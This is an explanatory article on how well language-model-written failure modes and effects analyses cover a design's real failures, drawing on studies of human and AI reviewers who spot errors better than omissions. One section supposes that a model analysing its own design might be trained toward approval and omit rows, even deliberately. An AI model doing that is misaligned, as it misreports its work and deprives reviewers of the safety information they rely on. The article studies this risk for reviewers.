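# Finding what a machine-written failure modes and effects analysis leaves out

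## What an FMEA is and how AI systems write them

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a product could fail, and what would follow, while there is still time to change the design. Engineers go through the design part by part and fill in a table. Each row covers one failure mode, meaning one way a part or function can fail, along with its causes, its effects and whatever the design already does about it. The US armed forces wrote the first formal procedure in 1949, and NASA, carmakers and medical device makers later adopted the method. The standard IEC 60812 describes it for industry in general, and carmakers follow a handbook that the American and German industry groups AIAG and VDA published jointly in 2019.

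Language models now write these tables too. A reader can check each row of a machine-written FMEA against the design, but this check doesn't reveal omissions, which are real failure modes of the design that have no row. The problem gets worse when the AI system that wrote the table (the author model, from here on) also produced the design.

### The procedure

The analysts first set a boundary between the product and what lies outside it, such as the wall socket, the nurse and the hospital network. They then divide the product into parts and write down what each part has to do. These functions matter more than the parts list, because a failure mode is a way that a part can fail to perform its function. A battery, for example, may have to deliver enough current, last a certain time and stay cool, and it can fail at each of these.

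The analysts then ask how each function could go wrong, using a few general patterns as a guide: the function may be absent, too strong, too weak, or intermittent, or it may happen when nobody wants it. They trace the effects of each failure mode up through the product to the user, and its causes down into the smaller parts.

*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from the AIAG-VDA handbook about an electric car window. The example analyzes the commutation system, which passes current between the coils of the window motor. Its failure mode is that it intermittently connects the wrong coils. The cause is one level down, in a small carrier that bends where it touches a carbon brush. The effect is one level up, in the motor, which turns too slowly and too weakly. In a separate table for the carrier,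 the bending would be the failure mode. A design therefore has no definite number of failure modes until someone sets the level of detail, which matters for anyone who wants to count the missing ones.

Analysts can work from the bottom up or from the top down. Younus and colleagues write that IEC 60812 starts from the components and follows each failure up through the system, while the AIAG-VDA handbook starts from failures of the whole system and works down. An analysis is only as complete as its list of parts if it is bottom-up, or its list of functions if it is top-down.

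The team then ranks the rows. In the traditional scheme, it rates each row from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how hard the failure is to notice before it does harm). The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. This measure is crude because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can get the same score. The 2019 handbook replaced it with a lookup table that assigns each row a priority for action. Under either scheme, the team works on the worst rows first, changes the design or adds a safeguard, and rates those rows again.

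Most FMEAs also rest on ground rules that are easy to overlook. A typical set assumes that only one failure exists at a time, that every input to the part under study is correct, and that power is available. These rules keep the table to a manageable size, but they also exclude some real failures.

### A syringe pump as an example

The example here is a hospital syringe pump designed by an AI system. The pump and all its figures are invented. A nurse loads a syringe and enters a dose rate. The controller calculates how fast the motor must run, and the motor turns a lead screw, a long threaded rod that pushes the plunger. A pressure sensor detects a blocked line, an alarm calls the staff, and a battery keeps the pump running while a porter moves the patient. Three rows of its FMEA might look like this (S, O and D are the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection).

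| Part and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | S | O | D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor: detect a blocked line | Reads too low | Cleaning fluid gets in and shifts the zero point | Pump pushes against the blockage; patient gets no drug, then a sudden surplus when the line clears | Self-test at power-on | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
| Lead screw: turn rotation into plunger travel | Nut slips on the thread | Wear | Plunger moves less than the controller counts; patient gets too little drug | Yearly check of flow rate | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
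| Battery: power the pump away from the mains | Goes flat while the display still shows charge | Aged cells | Infusion stops during transport | Alarm sounds when the infusion stops | 8 | 5 | 2 | 80 |

On these invented ratings, the sensor ranks first and the battery last. The failure in the battery row resembles a real one. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a Class I recall notice, its most serious kind, for the software of a Fresenius Kabi infusion pump. According to AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026), one of the two faults was that pumps running on battery for long periods could display the remaining charge incorrectly. That device is a large-volume pump, which works differently from a syringe pump, but the failure mode applies to both.

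### Related methods

An FMEA traces a fault forward to its consequences. Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event, such as "patient receives ten times the dose", and works back through the combinations of faults that could produce it. It can therefore cover cases that the one-failure-at-a-time rule in FMEA excludes.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less", "none" or "reverse" to each step of a process and asks what each deviation would mean.

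System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways a command can be hazardous: a necessary command is not given, an unsafe command is given, a command comes too early or too late, or a command stops too soon or lasts too long. STPA can therefore find accidents in which every part works as designed. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, says it can also find causes such as flawed assumptions and missing requirements.

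### How language-model tools produce the table

Given a one-line request, a language model can produce a plausible FMEA table from its training data. Most recent work is about adding to this basic setup. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) sorts 90 papers on language models in safety engineering by task. FMEA is the most common task, with 29 papers. Ten of those only discuss the idea. Eight fetch passages from stored documents and add them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), five rely on careful prompting alone, four store parts, failures and causes as a network of linked facts, and two train the model further on specialised data.

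*From Documents to Database* (Kabakci-Zorlu, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from IBM's research laboratory in Dublin that uses the retrieval approach. The user uploads a machine's operation and maintenance manuals. Software strips out page headers and similar clutter, has a language model summarise the tables, cuts the text into short passages and stores everything in a database that it can search by meaning. The user then types a brief description of the machine, and the system puts the closest passages into a prompt with formatting instructions. A rule-based program turns the model's answer into a list, which the user edits before the next round begins. The early rounds produce the boundary and the components. Later rounds add the ways each component degrades, what drives the degradation, and the maintenance that would prevent it.

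Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues warn that errors carry down the tree from one round to the next, so a wrong component leads to wrong degradation mechanisms. For a reviewer, though, a missing component is worse than a wrong one, which the reviewer can see and strike out. When a component is missing, its whole branch of rows is missing too, and nothing further down shows that the branch should exist. If the first round for the syringe pump returned everything except the alarm, no later round would cover how the alarm can fail.

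An earlier IBM tool, described by Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) in *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment*, works from old FMEAs instead of manuals. It searches a library of more than 700 expert-written FMEAs for ones on similar equipment, lets the user choose among them, and gives those to several language models as examples. Each run produces its own list of components. The tool then groups entries that mean the same thing and counts how many lists contain each. Someone has to set how many lists a component must appear in to be kept. Requiring only one makes the merged list longer but lets in more mistakes, while requiring all of them leaves mostly correct entries but drops real components that only one run produced. The tool applies this threshold before any expert sees the list.

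The main appeal of AI drafting is speed. A reliability engineer with decades of experience used the tool to make 100 new FMEAs. Lynch and colleagues report that each took about four hours to generate, review and correct, compared with several days by the traditional method. IBM sells AI drafting of FMEAs as part of its Maximo maintenance software.

AI systems can work from drawings instead of text. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, start with architecture diagrams of car systems, which show a system's units and the signals that pass between them. A general-purpose model identifies and classifies the components and signals, then fills in a complete FMEA sheet, including ratings, which a human expert validates. The extraction was 92% accurate against an expert's reading, but badly drawn diagrams made the output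 markedly worse, and the models could not reliably suggest new ways to detect a failure. A diagram also contains only the connections that somebody drew, so heat spreading from the pump's motor to its pressure sensor will not appear as a signal.

Customer complaints are another possible source. A model can sort through thousands of them, keep those that mention both a part and a problem, and turn each into a candidate row. For example, a nurse's remark that the pump "only beeped ages after the line kinked" becomes a row for late detection of a blockage. This doesn't work for a new design, which has no complaints yet.

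Some developers split the work among several AI agents. In *Chat-of-Thought* (2025), agents with fixed roles discuss a draft and refine it over several rounds, and an expert checks the result.

All of these tools rely on a human to approve the output, and regulators expect this. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small drug manufacturer in Michigan that had used AI agents to write its specifications and procedures. The firm had never validated its manufacturing process, which the law requires. Its owner told inspectors that she had not known of the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it. The FDA replied that an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must review and clear any AI output. The letter does not concern an FMEA, but a reviewer of a machine-written FMEA can miss an omission for the same reason that the owner could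 have read every document the agent wrote without finding the requirement, which was in none of them.

The tool can also go wrong in ways a reader of the finished table will not notice. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools as a class. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved validation errors.

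### When one system writes both the design and the FMEA

So far the model has analysed designs made by people. Engineers are also trying language models to draft designs. *Context operations to architecture modelling output from large language models* (2026) covers criteria for judging the system architectures these models produce. When the same model drafts the design and writes its FMEA, the FMEA loses much of its value as a second look.

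In a traditional FMEA, a facilitator brings together experts from different fields to check the design. A service technician, for example, knows things about worn lead screws that the software engineer does not. A model that analyses a design it produced relies on the same knowledge, with the same gaps, that it used to produce the design.

The battery row of the invented pump has a detection rating of 2 because an alarm sounds when the infusion stops. If the design powers the alarm from the same battery as the motor, a flat battery silences the alarm too. The FMEA should have a row for that, but it has none. If the design was based on the assumption that the alarm always has power, the analysis probably is too, and the usual ground rule that power is available makes the gap look like good practice. The omission also makes the battery row wrong. Without a working alarm, its detection rating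 should be more like 9, which raises its product from 80 to 360 and moves it from the bottom of the ranking to the top. A reviewer who checks the battery row by itself would miss this, because the alarm looks like a sensible control.

A model that writes the FMEA for its own design may also be biased towards getting that design approved. Human designers want their product approved, which is one reason companies ask outsiders to review it. Training can have a similar effect on a model if its developers rewarded it for designs that passed review. It could discourage the model from adding rows to the FMEA, since each one gives the reviewer another reason to object. At worst, the model might leave out rows on purpose. Gangopadhyay and colleagues hold that in medical-device work nobody can treat a language model's output as independent safety assessment, even when people designed the device. The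 case for independence is weaker still when the model is assessing its own design.

The reviewer, who may be a person, a team or a second AI system, must then decide whether to rely on the table for some stated purpose, such as letting the pump into a clinical trial. Part of that job is getting easier. At the Chinese carmaker SAIC, a single FMEA can run from 2,000 to 20,000 rows, and engineers used to check only samples. Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (2026) reports that AI agents there now go through whole tables before a human re-checks the results. But a table can pass a check of all 20,000 rows and still lack the one about the alarm. The reviewer also has to judge which failure modes of the design have no row, how much harm the worst of them could do, and whether anyone has searched for them hard enough to justify relying on the table.

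## Why reviewers can check the listed failures but not see the missing ones

Each row of an FMEA is a claim about one specific failure, so a reviewer knows where to look and can finish checking it, whether or not the claim is right. According to the first row of the syringe pump's table, cleaning fluid can get into the pressure sensor and make it read too low. To check that, a reviewer can examine the seal around the sensor, find out what the ward cleans its pumps with, and wet a sensor on a bench to see whether its zero point moves.

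The claim that nothing is missing covers every failure mode the pump has, including those nobody wrote down. A reviewer can refute it by finding one omission, such as the flat battery that also silences the alarm, but can't prove it by checking the listed rows, because 200 rows can all be correct while a 201st is missing.

Let T be the set of rows in the table and F the set of real failure modes, at whatever level of detail the analysts have settled on. A reviewer who goes through the rows is measuring precision, |T ∩ F| / |T|, the share of rows that describe a real failure mode. Both numbers in that fraction are counts of rows the reviewer can see. Completeness is recall, |T ∩ F| / |F|, the share of real failure modes that have a row, and nobody knows the size of F. Suppose (with invented figures) that the pump's table has 50 rows and 48 of them describe real failure modes, so precision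 is 96%. Recall is also 96% if the pump has 50 real failure modes, but 40% if it has 120, and the reviewer would see the same table in both cases.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, make a similar argument about the answer keys and software tests that language models write. A reviewer can see and challenge an extra item in an answer key, but has to redo the author's work to find a missing one. They add that review which only removes items biases a list further towards omission. After several rounds of such review, an FMEA could have almost no wrong rows and still be no more complete than the first draft.

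Reviewers can still find missing rows. Once somebody thinks of the alarm losing power, they can see within a minute that the table has no row for it. Thinking of such failures is harder, and the evidence on how well people and language models do it is mostly discouraging.

### Human reviewers

In the classic experiment, published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. It had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch read "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 delays due to a car not starting came from each branch. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the design and the numbers.

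One group saw the whole tree, and two other groups saw it with three of its six branches removed. A student who noticed the missing branches should have raised the estimate for "all other problems" to include them. The last column of the table shows what that estimate would have been, based on the estimates of people who saw the whole tree.

| Who saw the cut tree | Missing branches | "Other", whole tree | "Other", cut tree | "Other", if people had noticed |
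|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students moved about 6 percentage points into "other" when they should have moved 39. The rest went to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%, although nothing about batteries had changed. The students did this even though their instructions included a warning that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

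The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since on the same cut tree the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing weight and the students 16%. But mechanics who saw the whole tree blamed the ignition system for a quarter of all failures, and those who saw a tree without it mostly failed to make up the difference. The groups were small (only 13 mechanics saw the whole tree), so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. I trust the direction more, because an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a cut tree but didn't adjust fully.

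A second study by Fischhoff's team may matter more to someone deciding whether to rely on an FMEA. People who saw a fault tree with branches removed also judged the car less likely overall to fail to start. If FMEA reviewers react the same way, an omission hides one failure mode and also makes the whole design look safer.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. The first was availability. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page comes to mind less easily. The second was ambiguity. When it's unclear which branch a cause belongs to, people may file a missing cause under a branch they can see, so that a bad starter cable becomes a battery problem. The third was credibility, the assumption that whoever drew the tree listed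 everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and they looked separately at how people came up with causes and how they sorted them. They found that availability was a broad problem and ambiguity made it worse, while credibility explained none of the effect.

If misplaced trust isn't why reviewers overlook missing causes, telling them to be suspicious of a machine-written table probably won't help much. They need something that brings those causes to mind.

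These experiments carry over only so far, because the participants were dividing up percentages and nobody asked them to look for missing branches. A reviewer asked to do that might do better. But experts have missed things in real safety work too. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems for its reactor core. Their control cables ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems. The invented pump has the same flaw on a smaller scale, because its motor and alarm share a battery.

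### Machine reviewers

Language models are also much better at spotting errors than omissions. A second AI system reviewing the table would therefore probably have the same weakness, even though it doesn't get tired and has been trained on more text than any service technician has read.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) made finding omissions about as easy as it can be. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked which lines were gone. The documents were poems, number sequences, and code changes from GitHub. They measured performance by F1 score, which falls when a model misses a removed line or names a line that wasn't removed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and no model got above 40% on the code changes. When the team inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested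 scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what models of late 2026 can do. An ordinary file-comparison program would also get nearly all of the test right. The likely cause of the models' errors is of more lasting interest. A language model relates each piece of text to the other pieces in front of it, and a gap isn't a piece of text. When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 36% on average. An FMEA reviewer can't use this fix, because they would need to know where a gap was to mark it. Fu and colleagues also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a good FMEA, which has few omissions, may be harder to review than a poor one.

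Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in answer keys and had models review the keys without an original to compare with. The models caught extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After allowing for false alarms on correct keys, the models' detection rate for missing items was barely distinguishable from zero.

The most thorough test so far comes from medicine, where clinics use AI scribes to listen to consultations and draft notes for patients' records. To check those notes at scale, companies use an LLM judge, another model that compares each note with the consultation transcript and points out errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured whether such judges detect when a note leaves something out.

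The team first needed notes with known omissions. Public collections pair consultation transcripts with clinicians' notes, but all 98 of the clinicians' notes that the team audited disagreed with their transcripts in some way that mattered. So the team had a model extract a list of facts from each transcript, had other models criticise the list, and used it to repair the note. They then made flawed copies of the repaired notes, which gave them 500 pairs of one intact note and one flawed note. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered one in the other 202. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed verification. The others failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

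The main experiment compared eight judge designs, all running on the same GPT-family model. They differed in whether the judge had to check accuracy alone or completeness as well, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether the team asked it once or eight times. The first measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the intact version, with ties counting half, so guessing would score 0.5 on average. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

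In real use, a judge has no intact version of the note to compare with, and the results were worse under that condition. The best of the designs that gave a score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The yes-or-no designs that had to check completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the intact ones.

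Fox and colleagues then tried to fix the judges in five ways. Three were already part of the eight designs: a wider brief, a different answer format and more votes. These mostly made the judge flag more or fewer of both intact notes and notes with omissions. The fourth was to change the wording of the prompt. Composo, the company where the team works, already used a judge whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions helped a little, raising detection from 13% to 26% without increasing false alarms, but the judge was already flagging 12% of intact notes, which the team considers too many for practical use. The fifth was an automatic optimiser that repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the versions that scored better. None of its gains held up on new consultations.

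All of these judges had to answer without reasoning first, which is a limitation because a reviewer with a current model would normally let it reason. Giving the plain judge a large reasoning budget raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a held-out part of the benchmark. It also got better at detecting added and altered content, so the gap didn't close. The choice of model also matters. Two of the designs, run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The better of the two flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and only 2% of the intact ones, which no GPT-based design had managed. Stronger models will probably score higher still, and anyone who quotes a detection rate should name the model.

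Physicians may not be worse at catching omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only between a quarter and a third of each. This doesn't contradict the fault tree experiments, which never compared omissions with other mistakes. The task also differed from checking a note against a transcript, so it gives only a rough comparison between people and machines. Across the published studies Fox's team collected, human detection rates run from about 25% to 92%, with the higher figures coming from easier tasks. With a range that wide, a company can't assume a rate for its own reviewers, but it can measure one by deleting known rows from a finished table and seeing whether reviewers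 notice.

### Listing what should be there first

Changing the task did help the machine judges. A model asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing to look up, so Fox and colleagues had the judge list the facts that the note ought to contain and check them one at a time, with questions such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?"

In the first of two methods for finding omissions, a model extracts the important facts from the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by how serious it would be to omit them. A checker then looks for each fact in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing and identifies that fact. This method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones.

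The second method uses a prompt written by the failed optimiser, which instructs the judge to list the facts first and then check each one. The judge had never had room to do this. Once given a reasoning budget, it caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission using the same prompt, with 6.2% false alarms and at a tenth of the cost per note. It returns only a score, so a person still has to work out what is missing.

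Both methods did better on the omissions graded critical, catching 40% and 59% of them, but a reviewer who relied on either would still miss most omissions overall.

The team gave the ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked it for a single overall score. Its result on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. When the checker had to give a verdict on every fact in a similar list, the result was 0.79. The team estimates that the list accounts for about a third of the gain and the separate verdicts for the rest. For an FMEA, this suggests that reviewers should record which row covers each expected failure mode, because reading a list of them and then forming a general impression of the table will help little.

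The way the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the expected facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On the held-out notes, a cut-off on this average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms. A reviewer told that an FMEA covers 95% of a list should therefore ask which items are missing.

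Both methods missed nearly all omissions of one kind. In 57 pairs, the team removed a fact from its proper place, but a restatement of it remained elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading. The pipeline caught none of these omissions and the single prompt caught four. It's debatable how serious such a gap is in a medical note, since a careful reader could still find the fact. It can be serious in an FMEA, where the pump's alarm appears in the battery row as a control. Anyone who searches the table for "alarm" will find it, even though no row covers how the alarm itself can fail.

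There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, and his team designed the pipeline. The team has published the benchmark, the judgements on it and the prompts, so others can check the work. In a blind comparison of the pipeline with the best ordinary judge, on ten notes where the two disagreed, a physician sided with the pipeline every time, but that physician was also an author. The pipeline also resembles the procedure used to build the benchmark, which could give it an unfair advantage. However, a cruder fact-by-fact method with different prompts separated flawed notes from intact ones about equally well.

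The results also changed on real notes from three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which an earlier audit had confirmed no errors. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of those false alarms may be omissions that the earlier audit missed, a common problem in measuring omissions. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold, it caught 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission at a 5% false alarm rate.

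The biggest difference between checking an FMEA and checking a clinical note is that the note has a transcript. The transcript contains everything the note should, and a model can extract it almost perfectly. In a test on consultations for which people had already written fact lists, the extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts. A new design has no equivalent source. The pump's design documents describe how it should work, and they may never mention cleaning fluid. The list of expected failure modes has to come from somebody's knowledge, and comparing it with the FMEA table won't reveal a failure mode missing from both. The detection rates from medicine are therefore probably optimistic for FMEA. Engineers can generate part of the list mechanically by crossing every function with every type of deviation and every phase of use, but that only helps with functions somebody has written down.

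Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, base their expectations on past practice instead. Their detector checks AI-written summaries of hospital stays. They trained it on 5,000 admissions at a large academic medical center, using clinician-written summaries to teach it which sentences in a patient's record usually make it into the summary. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences a clinician would most likely have included, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one.

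Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which system had made them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from this detector, compared with 3.3 from a system in which a language model judged importance by itself. The study doesn't show how many omissions both systems missed, because the clinicians saw only what the systems had flagged.

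A maker of infusion pumps could try building a similar detector from its old FMEAs and complaint files. It would probably be good at flagging a table that lacks a row for worn lead screws when every earlier pump's table had one. It would be much less likely to detect the omission of a failure mode that is new to this design or that the company's engineers had always left out.

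## How much human and machine analyses leave out

A reviewer can't count the rows missing from a particular FMEA, so it helps to know how many are usually missing. The standard for a machine-written FMEA is one written by a team of experts, since that is normally the alternative, and these teams miss a lot.

### Two hospital teams

In 2009, two teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust carried out separate FMEAs of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into five main steps. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

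Together the teams named 83 different failures, and each missed 33 that the other found. Each team found only 34% of the failures on the other's list and 60% of those on the combined list. Part of the difference between the lists may come from how finely each team split its failures, and some of the 83 may not be worth including.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then looked for failures that both teams had missed. They searched the trust's database of incidents reported by staff and found 52 reports from three years that concerned the two drugs. Only 22 fell within the scope of the FMEAs, which had excluded children and dialysis patients, for example. Thirteen of the 22 described types of failure that the teams had listed. Of the nine that the teams had missed, seven involved omitted doses and two involved drug charts that gave the wrong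 route of administration.

The teams understood the main steps of the process. One of the researchers shadowed ward pharmacists for two weeks and drew a separate flowchart, which had the same main steps as the teams' own. Those steps included giving the drug, but neither team had listed the possibility that nobody would give it.

Nine out of 22 is 41%, but with so few reports the true share could plausibly be from about 23% to 61%. This is a share of incidents rather than failure modes, and the nine incidents involve only two missing types of failure. Omitted doses alone account for about a third of the reports. An FMEA can therefore lack very few rows and still miss much of what goes wrong in practice. The database is also incomplete, because it contains only what staff noticed and chose to report.

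Shebl and colleagues also sent the finished analyses to 56 people who had been invited to join the teams but hadn't taken part. Three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had missed important failures in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. Another questioned the scoring scales, and the third had nothing to add. Three replies are too few to show how often a fresh reader finds a missed failure.

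### What the scores for machine-written analyses measure

An equivalent figure for language models is hard to find, because most evaluations measure something other than the share of failure modes that a model finds. For example, the 92% accuracy that Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy report for car diagrams covers only signals and components. Their other figure, 70% to 90%, is for the severity, occurrence and detection ratings, so an analysis could score well on both and still omit half the failure modes.

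Similarity to an expert's document isn't a reliable guide to quality either. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same piping diagram and had each produce full HAZOP worksheets. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert-prepared worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets share a lot of standard wording, which is probably why a poor one can resemble a good one.

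*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) reports a similar gap for systems engineering documents. Text-comparison software couldn't distinguish carefully prompted AI output from an expert's work, but a close reading found requirements fixed too early, numbers without any basis and needless detail. These are mistakes in what the models wrote, not omissions, and the documents weren't hazard analyses. Still, the result is a reason not to accept an FMEA just because it reads like an expert's work.

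Models do better when somebody has already written the failures down. Two experts and three language models extracted failure modes from the same 100 negative reviews by car owners. GPT-4 agreed substantially with the experts on 91% of the reviews, GPT-4o on 87% and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 80%. GPT-4o overlooked a complaint that three child seats wouldn't fit in the back row. The experts also missed a failure mode that a model found in a remark about poor handling in rain and snow.

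This kind of extraction is harder when the text only implies some of the causes. Venkatesh, Oudmans and Zurfluh (2026), in *ACE*, tested small open models on four written accounts of this kind. The three models they chose for further work recovered between 48% and 56% of the causal links. Analysing a new design is harder still, because many of the failures a model needs to identify aren't in any text it receives.

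### What models leave out

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) provides the closest thing to a measured recall. It describes a system in which a neural network identifies an aircraft engine fault from sensor data and a language model writes a report explaining it. The developers compared the reports with an FMEA for the engine. The reports covered 34% of the FMEA's causal chains (the paths from a cause to its effects) when the model relied on its own knowledge, and 71% when its prompt included knowledge from the FMEA.

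The lower figure roughly indicates how much the model might omit if it wrote the FMEA itself. It could be too pessimistic, since a diagnostic report doesn't need to mention every chain. By coincidence, it also equals one hospital team's score against the other, which shows why a low score against an expert list doesn't prove that a model is worse than a second team of experts would be.

Fault trees give a more detailed view. In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) set up a version of GPT-4 to build fault trees from short descriptions of four systems. They ran it 15 to 20 times on each system and compared the results with trees drawn by people. They report no overall recall figure, partly because some omissions matter far more than others.

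The model's analysis of an aircraft's wheel brakes covered the normal and alternate braking systems, down to individual valves and sensors, but never included the emergency brake without further prompting. A typical first tree for a tank that must not overfill had an entry for a push button failing, but that entry was missing from the corrected version after several rounds of prompting about other parts of the tree. A reviewer who asks for corrections should therefore compare the new version with the old one, as well as check that the correction is there.

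The model also made mistakes in combining failures. A fault tree uses an AND gate where several things must all fail and an OR gate where one failure is enough. In an aircraft's cabin air supply, both air-conditioning packs had to work, so the loss of either was a failure. The model kept joining the two with an AND gate, apparently because the description contained the word "both". With an AND gate, the tree shows a failure only when both packs are lost. A reviewer who ticked off the events would find both packs in the tree and could easily miss that it left out a serious single failure.

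Clegg and colleagues typically needed five to ten attempts to correct an analysis. They found that this worked well if users were confident in their own assessment of the system, so it doesn't much help a reviewer who wants to find out what they don't already know.

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2024), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, asked product safety professionals to judge FMEAs written by ChatGPT 3.5, instead of comparing the FMEAs with a list. ChatGPT wrote them in November 2023 for six kinds of consumer product with a history of recalls, including hammers, window blinds and fire extinguishers. Thirteen experts made 24 assessments covering five of the products. In 19 assessments, the expert rated the completeness of the failure modes as good or better.

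This rating reflects how complete the lists looked, and the fault tree experiments on students and mechanics suggest that people are poor judges of completeness. One expert did notice that the analysis of the fire extinguisher listed other key components but left out the pressure vessel, which is so critical that outside inspectors regularly check it.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT 3.5 are old models, and newer ones may well avoid these particular mistakes. But the evaluations with newer models, such as the one of radiotherapy software below, mostly measure other things, so there is no good figure for how much recall has improved.

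### What models find that experts missed

The Radiation Planning Assistant, developed at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, is software that outlines organs and tumours on a patient's scan and plans the radiotherapy. Experts had already carried out two FMEAs of it. One covered a single type of treatment plan and listed 68 failure modes, and the other covered the wider process and listed 290.

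In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could add anything to the two earlier FMEAs. Team members with at least three years' experience of the software each questioned a model of their choice: ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or one of two open models. Some gave it the user manual, and others steered it towards particular risks, such as errors in handling data. The models produced 190 candidates. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that were in neither earlier FMEA.

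Most of the 79 were minor. The experts gave them an average risk priority number of 36, and only three scored above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. All three involved confusion about who was responsible for checking the software's work. In the highest-scoring one, at 360, a user skips the quality checks because they assume the software has already done them. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that this could happen, although they said their own procedures made it less likely.

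How new these failures are depends on what one counts as a separate failure mode. An earlier FMEA already had a row for staff not performing a necessary quality check because they trusted the automated plan too much. Nair and colleagues treat theirs as a separate failure mode because its cause is confusion about roles. Another team might have added that cause to the existing row.

The study shows that two expert analyses, one of them with 290 rows, still had gaps that a model could help fill. It doesn't show how much the models would have left out by themselves, because the team removed everything already in the earlier FMEAs and didn't measure how much of those lists the models reproduced. The team members also knew the software well and kept refining their questions, so an engineer who types in a single request will probably get a poorer list.

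Work on other products offers some support. Younus and colleagues cite work by Xu (2025) in which ChatGPT suggested failure modes that human analysts had missed. The case studies included electric scooters and car seats.

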